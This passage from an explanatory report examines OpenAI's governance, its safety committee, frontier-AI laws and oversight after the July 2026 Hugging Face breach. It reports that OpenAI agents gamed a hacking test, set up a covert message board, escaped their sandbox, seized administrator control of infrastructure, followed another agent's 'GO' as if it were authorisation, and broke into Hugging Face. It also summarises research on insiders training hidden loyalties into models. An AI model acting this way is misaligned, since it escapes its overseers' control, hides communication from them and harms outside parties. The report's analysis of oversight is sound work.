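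A second supervisor is useful even if the commitments are nearly identical. If one state's attorney general lost interest in OpenAI, or wanted to avoid upsetting a large employer, the other could still act. California has an obvious reason for such caution, since OpenAI provides thousands of jobs there, according to the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general has a strong claim to enforce the duties of both sets of directors, because Delaware law governs those duties.

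### A halt order, step by step

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model could help an amateur attack a city's water supply. The model scores just within the limits in OpenAI's safety framework, so the executives plan to release it on Monday. The Thursday before, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) votes to halt the release until the company adds another safeguard.

The contract obliges the company to comply, and the company's directors cannot refuse because of lost revenue. If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue it for breach of contract or replace its directors. If the Foundation did not do so, either attorney general could go to court and argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected the mission.

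For any of this to happen, the SSC must know about the test results. The memorandum entitles the SSC's chair to what the company's board receives. If the testers' report reaches an executive but not the board, the chair has no automatic right to see it. The Foundation can demand access to the research and staff that it reasonably needs, and its judgement prevails if the company disagrees, but it has to know what to ask for.

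The company might also deny that a decision concerns safety and security. Bracy and Aguilar (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, note that the company's charter does not define "safety and security". The SSC's contract and the 2024 resolution that set out its powers might define it, but OpenAI has published neither. An attack on a water supply clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a military contract or a decision to save money on monitoring does.

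The memorandum states that the SSC can halt a release, but not that it can halt a training run or an internal test. The SSC might have that power anyway, because it oversees development and can require "mitigation measures". This matters in practice because the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test.

If the company defied the SSC, enforcement would depend on people who sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, counts 11 directors of the Foundation, nine of whom are also directors of the company. Those nine would have to decide whether to sue a company they run or dismiss themselves from its board. A majority of the full Foundation board is six, so the two independent directors would need at least four of the others to join them.

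Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans, so they can notice a problem earlier, and the two boards are less likely to work against each other. But a separate Foundation exists mainly to overrule the company when the two disagree, and the memorandum does little to prepare dual directors for this beyond requiring annual training on their duties.

Money could also affect the Foundation's judgement. Its warrant gives it more shares only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC toward faster releases. Some directors also have financial interests of their own. The report card points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI called these ties "evidence of self-dealing"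 in a letter to Bonta, ArcaMax reported, but the allegation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

### The committee's record

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a release, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. He also said that it had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the trial transcript in an update on OpenAI's compliance.

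His testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC's power is real. However, OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, and its willing compliance does not show what would happen if it refused.

The same September 2026 update found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The Foundation had hired staff to give away money but had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

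The SSC may have unannounced help, because the company must lend staff to the Foundation on request. But employees who depend on the company for their careers may be reluctant to help stop its products. Opponents of OpenAI wrote the update. One of them, Tyler Whitmer, is a lawyer for groups that have since sued OpenAI.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. While at OpenAI, he helped develop a standard method of training chatbots, and he later founded a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote, according to the Italian site TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

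His appointment gives the SSC more technical knowledge and a member who is openly worried about losing control of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the SSC that way. In September, for example, they did not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

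The company's annual report could answer such questions. OpenAI had not published one by September, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum says "at least annually" without naming a date, so OpenAI could argue that the report is not late. Its replies to critics this autumn have mostly concerned technical safeguards and its own investigations of incidents, with little about the SSC.

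### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The Foundation had more formal power in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, than it has now. It then managed the whole business, and investors could not vote on its directors. Four of its six directors supported the dismissal and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nobody could overrule the four directors who fired Sam Altman, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed it too. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman returned.

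A halt order would probably meet less resistance than the board's removal of Sam Altman did in 2023. Employees would have to wait, but they would not lose a leader they like, and some of them may have asked for the delay. The SSC could also cite test results, while the 2023 directors gave the staff little explanation. But if an order threatened the company's survival, for example by holding back an important model for a year, employees whose wealth depends on their shares might again decide to leave.

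Since the restructuring, investors can also remove some of the company's directors with two thirds of the shareholder vote, a formal power they lacked in 2023. They cannot use it against Kolter or Christiano, who are not directors of the company. The Foundation's board could still replace the two on the SSC, and nine of that board's members would hear investors' complaints at the company's board meetings.

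### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued it in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the charity into a business. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

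After a three-week trial in May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Musk said he would appeal.

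The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict also does not establish that donors can never enforce a charity's purpose, although they traditionally have no right to sue over a gift unless they reserved one. But the case shows that relying on a donor for enforcement is risky, because a donor may sue late and for his own reasons; Musk owned a competitor by the time of the trial.

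Musk asked Bonta's office to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. The office declined in April 2025 because it did not see how his action served the public interest, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. According to PYMNTS, it also worried that he might be trying to use the charity's resources for his own ends. A group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for OpenAI that February.

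Under California's Government Code, the attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, longer than a donor has, so Musk's defeat does not stop Bonta from raising similar complaints. Bonta has promised not to object to the restructuring itself, but the promise depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. In a statement published by the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI urged him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

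### California goes to court

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The two claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither depends on a charity controlling OpenAI, so Bonta could bring the same kind of case against Google or Meta. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed the same month, names OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX companies.

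Bonta may have preferred these laws because they offer remedies that the memorandum lacks. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The penalties may be small, since OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000. A court could count far more if it treated every misled customer as a separate violation. The most important remedy is probably an injunction, which could bind both the Foundation and the company without relying on the SSC for enforcement.

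OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published independent reports and cooperated with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed them, and a case like this can take years.

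Several people and bodies can now try to hold OpenAI to its mission or its safety promises, but each has a different weakness.

| Who | Main route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC | Requires safeguards or halts a release | Part-time members who depend on the company for information |
| The Foundation's board | Replaces the company's directors or sues the company | Nine of its 11 members also direct the company |
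| The attorneys general | Enforce charity law and the 2025 commitments; sue under other state laws | Slow, and dependent on an elected official's priorities |
| The company's shareholders | Sue over the balance of interests, if they own enough stock | Usually want profit |
| Donors | Claim breach of a charitable trust | May have no right to sue, or may sue too late |
| Advocacy groups | Petition officials; sue under consumer law | Cannot enforce the memorandum themselves |

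### What an IPO would leave in place

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 and plans to list in 2027 but has not set a date, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Class N is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors. The charter would still contain the mission-only rule, and the memorandum would stay in force unless both sides agreed to end it.

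Selling the 26% would, however, make the Foundation's power to choose directors less secure. Investors could then reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director without the Foundation voting against them. They could remove up to a third of the board each year. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but it might hesitate to choose people whom investors would also remove.

Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the offering. Outsiders have not seen the contract, so the SSC's rights are harder for them to check than the Class N powers. If OpenAI must publish the contract or describe it in its prospectus, investors may learn what "safety and security" means before the public learns it from the annual report.

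A listing would also put more pressure on the people making these decisions. In December 2026 Brockman told employees that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business results and that most projects should aim to deliver within about six months. The SSC could still halt a release under that schedule, but each delay would be more expensive and more visible.

An ordinary sale of shares probably does not require 21 days' notice to Bonta, unless it changes who controls the company or weakens Class N. He could still ask about the terms at one of his office's quarterly meetings with OpenAI's executives.

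## From the research team to the board: who decides to train, release or stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but most decisions about a model never reach a committee of directors. Researchers decide what to train, testers decide what to measure, and executives decide whether to go ahead. Each large developer describes at least part of this process in a safety framework, a published document that states which risks the developer tests for, what safeguards it applies and who decides.

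### Who tests, advises and decides

At OpenAI, staff test every new frontier model before release and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in any of the three, then recommends releasing it, testing it further or adding safeguards.

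The group only advises. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision, as Stokel-Walker notes, and can reject the recommendation. The SSC oversees these decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, excluding highly sensitive details, so Altman could not easily ignore a warning without the staff finding out.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. After testers reported on a model's capabilities and colleagues and outside experts commented, the two decided together whether the safeguards were adequate. They told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

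Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds its Gemini models, relies on committees. The 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* set "alert thresholds" in its tests. If a model reaches one, staff write a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review. The company can release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after the responsible body accepts the written case that it is safe enough.

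| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Safety staff | Safety staff | Safety staff |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside experts | Safety staff, through a response plan |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
| Can overrule | SSC, on releases; the company's board | The board | Google's leadership and Alphabet's board |
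| Is told | SSC; employees who ask | The board and the trust | Government authorities, for some serious unmitigated risks |

OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone to release a model. Anthropic's needed the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, although in 2025 that officer was Jared Kaplan, a fellow founder. DeepMind's councils make it harder for one person to push a release through, but also harder to say afterwards who was responsible, because the framework does not name an individual who decides.

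### Training and internal use

A model can do damage before its release, for example if it escapes from a test or thieves copy it. OpenAI's framework therefore includes rules for earlier stages, and these rules depend on how dangerous the model is.

| Stage | Model at the High level | Model at the Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Security controls | Stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
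| Use by OpenAI's staff | Security controls; for hacking ability, also safeguards against the model itself if the use is large-scale | The same safeguards as in training |
| Public release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The same, on top of the safeguards during development |

"Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers a system used only by OpenAI's staff if the system is a substantial advance in capability. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered.

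OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI had promised in its framework to provide an update before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain, the coalition of critics, objects that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August with the April 2025 text still in place, and was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the framework only requires it to specify adequate safeguards, and that it did so in separate announcements. In either case, OpenAI itself decided what counted as complying with the rule.

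OpenAI had already said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states only that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC, so it is unclear when either body must see them.

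The framework is also largely voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain objects that this second document mostly covers publicly released models and leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging risks and safeguards. If so, OpenAI could change much of the chain of command in the first table without breaching the document it wrote for regulators.

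Anthropic and DeepMind also assess models before release. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for new tests when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold or six months of further improvements had accumulated. In September 2025 DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### How the EU code divides the work

A framework can name the person who approves a release without making anyone responsible for the risk from day to day. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is meant to fill this gap. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, and lists four jobs for developers to assign.

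| Job | Who might do it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Ownership | The head of research or product, with managers below | Manages the risks that their own work creates |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Helps the owners and checks on them |
| Assurance | Internal auditors, with outsiders where appropriate | Tells the overseers whether the system works |

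The most useful rule is that the executive in charge of monitoring should not also run the work that creates the risk. A head of research who wants a training run finished by Friday is responsible for making it safe, but someone without that deadline should check. Kaplan was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025, so he would not have been suitable for the monitoring job. A signatory can still comply by giving that job to someone else.

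Under the code, companies should also give each of these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and let employees challenge decisions about risk. The code does not give the monitoring executive a veto, so a chief risk officer who thinks a test should stop may have to persuade the head of research or the chief executive, unless the company's own rules let her stop it.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

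About 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that can carry out long computer tasks by themselves) took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of their attempts to cheat on a test of their hacking ability.

Most of what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. Three outside investigators, two of them from the research organisation METR, spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. The investigators' remit did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's investigation, so they could not confirm the company's account of who decided what.

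The first warnings came from training runs in May. OpenAI meant to keep many of its agents apart, but on 12 May one left a note for others in a shared store of software. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told.

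The researchers in charge of the training could presumably have paused it. The Safety Advisory Group might also have claimed authority, since it decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. But the model most responsible for the later attack was an experimental one that only a few employees used and OpenAI never planned to release, so perhaps nobody thought to ask the group.

On 27 June a security alarm led responders to the hacking test. They found agents using the store as a message board and as a route through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A hacking test is likely to set off security alarms, which may be why the staff were not more worried. OpenAI's account does not reveal who received the advice, or whether anyone more senior considered it.

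The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline. The leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed or understand how significant the agents' communication was, although responders had identified the board on 27 June and another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found, informed the software's supplier and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

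OpenAI can reasonably argue that the signs in May are easier to interpret in hindsight. Its decision to resume the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because it had learned two days earlier that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure. It has not said who approved the decision. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July a separate alarm at OpenAI started an investigation that found Hugging Face login details. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public a day later.

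Not For Private Gain argues that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals, but points out that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. The fact that the flaws were unknown excuses the failure to prevent the first escape better than the failure to pass on the news of it.

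### The pauses

OpenAI acted faster once it knew what had happened. On 20 July it stopped the hacking test. By 23 July it reported shutting down all work that used the experimental model and its close relatives, and on 25 July it stopped training that model and others derived from it. Staff later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, which shows that an order to stop can miss models if nobody has a complete list of what is running.

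In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the breach and to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's accounts do not identify who ordered either the July shutdowns or this pause.

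OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When the most serious alarms go off, the company's responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alarm had counted as severe enough, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false.

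Another escape tested the new arrangements on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. These are OpenAI's own figures. The response was clearly much quicker than in the summer, but someone must still decide to order a halt.

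### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

The public record does not show whether anyone told the SSC about the May warnings, the 27 June advice or the plan to resume on 7 July. OpenAI's technical report states that the investigation and repairs went through the company's "established safety governance processes" and describes the general roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC. It does not state when either body first heard of the problem. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee the investigation.

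Who failed depends partly on when the SSC learned of the escapes. If it learned only after 20 July, the executives and managers who did not report them are at fault. If it knew earlier and accepted the restart, it judged poorly. It might also have known but concluded that it could do little, because its clearest power is over releases and this was an internal test.

Changes among the safety staff may have made reporting harder. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the breach. These reports don't show that staff changes caused a warning to be lost.

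California's lawsuit over the breach may eventually produce better evidence. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Internal emails could show who received the warnings and when.

### Whose instructions a model follows

As AI models do more of a developer's work, it also matters whose orders the models are trained to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how its models should behave, including what to do if instructions conflict.

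OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". The company's most basic rules come first, and nobody who uses the model can override them. OpenAI's other system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then those from users. Text that a model finds on a web page or in a file has no authority by default, even if it is worded as an order. If a user pastes in a message that supposedly comes from a developer, the model should treat it as the user's own words.

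Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that use its Claude models, and then to users, though this is not a strict ranking. It also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If people disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, so an executive's private wishes do not automatically count as the company's.

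Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if a senior Anthropic employee secretly starts retraining it to obey him personally. The same applies if someone steals the model, or if the company's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power.

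The Model Spec has broad principles against using OpenAI's models to cause serious harms such as mass surveillance or to undermine people's participation in civic life. It gives less guidance on an OpenAI employee who bypasses the company's procedures. A model could follow the Spec's ranking of authority perfectly and still obey an improper order if the person giving it had access to the top level.

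A model may also fail to behave as the document describes. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on the company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Under the Model Spec, such a message would normally carry no authority. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods, although no person had put it in charge.

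Other agents refused to take part. The test also ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products, and the company later found that using them could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. This is encouraging for the public, but developers often remove safeguards when they test or study a model, which is when employees have the most freedom. Anthropic's constitution likewise covers only its mainstream, generally available models, and the company has specialised models that do not fully fit it.

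### Insiders who misuse their command of AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, perhaps including the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. In the past, anyone attempting this needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove much of that protection.

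The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could train hidden loyalties into a model, which might then pass them on to later models it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for hacking, planning or weapons development while everyone else had weaker ones.

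If AI agents did most of the research, staff would have less power inside a developer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees could reverse the decision because the company needed them. If a developer needed its staff less, their threats to resign would carry less weight, and a chief executive or board could more easily ignore their objections. Fewer people would also be able to notice and report an improper order.

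The proposed checks start with rules against helping a coup, which developers would build into their models and apply to their own staff. Developers should also keep records of how employees use powerful systems, have auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and protect models against secret changes. Several groups should have access to the most advanced capabilities, so that no small group has sole access. Governments should supervise AI projects more closely and buy systems from more than one company.

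Skeptics can object that a coup would require far more than a capable model. Its leaders would need control of armed forces, and officials, courts and the public would have to give way. This is a good reason to doubt that present systems could enable such a coup, but the argument is mainly about future systems that could replace people in many of those roles.

A more difficult objection is that these checks can undermine other kinds of safety. A model trained to refuse its developer's improper orders might also refuse a proper one, such as an instruction to correct a fault. Anthropic tries to limit this danger with a rule that Claude may decline to help but must not resist shutdown. But an insider who controls the training could then keep retraining the model until it obeyed, so the rule also weakens the protection against improper orders. Similarly, giving more people access to a dangerous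 capability makes it harder for one group to monopolise but easier for someone to steal or misuse.

The proposal to record and review what insiders do has fewer drawbacks. For example, a developer could require two people from different departments to approve any change to a model's basic rules, and send the record to a board committee. The chief executive would then need accomplices to make a secret change, and the directors would have a chance to discover it. The Hugging Face breach suggests that such records are of little use unless somebody reads them and passes on what they find.

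## What frontier-AI statutes let regulators demand and order

Recent statutes require developers to tell a public office some of what they know about their own risks. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report the worst incidents. The European Union (EU) can also take a model off its market, which no American state can do under its frontier-AI law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, though some of Illinois's main duties start a year later.

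### Whom the state laws bind

According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three state laws follow a common template with almost identical definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory with a rich parent company therefore counts as large.

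Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents, but the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers. A start-up with $100 million of revenue that trained a huge model and hid a critical incident would therefore break the law but would not risk the $1 million fine.

### What California requires

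SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover certain subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, checks its safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models that only its staff use. The law does not set the danger thresholds or the safeguards, so a company may write a weak framework, but it must follow the one it writes.

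When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

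- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that injures or kills someone;
- loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

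Under SB 53, only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company, demand the test results behind a summary or stop a model. Bonta can subpoena documents from companies, as he did with OpenAI, but he does not need SB 53 to do so.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules might soon be wrong, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The state therefore lets companies design their own precautions and collects evidence for later laws. The report accepts that California still has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and build its capacity to evaluate models, so for now the state relies much more on trusting companies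 than on verifying what they do.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law requires faster reports and creates a specialised regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, such as information about what a company did after an incident. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

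Large developers must also register. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the section gives the office no power to reject a complete and accurate statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day.

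In the statement, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did at any time in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of 50% or more. The developer must file again every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the information materially changes.

The form is less useful for identifying who controls a company. While OpenAI is private, it must name the OpenAI Foundation because the Foundation holds a 26% stake. If OpenAI goes public, it could stop naming the Foundation even if the Foundation still appoints its directors. Anthropic is already publicly traded and seems to have no owner with half of its stock, and its trust owns only one share. Its statement might therefore name neither the trust nor the founders unless the office asks for more.

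Illinois copied most of this in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Registration is annual and begins in January 2027. Incident reports are due within 72 hours and go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins in January 2028, as does a yearly independent audit that neither California nor New York requires. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

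### The EU's power over models

The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, an initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

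The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can ask a company for documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and the company must give them access to the model, which can include its source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require new safeguards. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

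The Act describes these measures as requests, but a company that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
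|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties bind | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; financial services office for registration | Attorney general; emergency agency for registration | European Commission |
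| What developers file | Framework, release reports, summaries on internal use | Same, plus ownership statement | Same as New York, plus audit report | Notice of the model; technical documents on request; safety framework under the code |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Power over a model | None in this law | None in this law | None in this law | Evaluate, require safeguards, restrict, withdraw or recall |
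| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The American deadlines in the table shorten to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Latham & Watkins expects one compliance programme, with modest changes, to satisfy all three states until the audits begin (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

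### One break-in under four laws

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, has grown into a large frontier developer with $20 billion in revenue and customers in all three states and the EU. Its engineers use an unreleased model to write software. On Monday 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that the model broke into a payroll company over the weekend and copied its records. The break-in causes $40 million in damage, but nobody is hurt.

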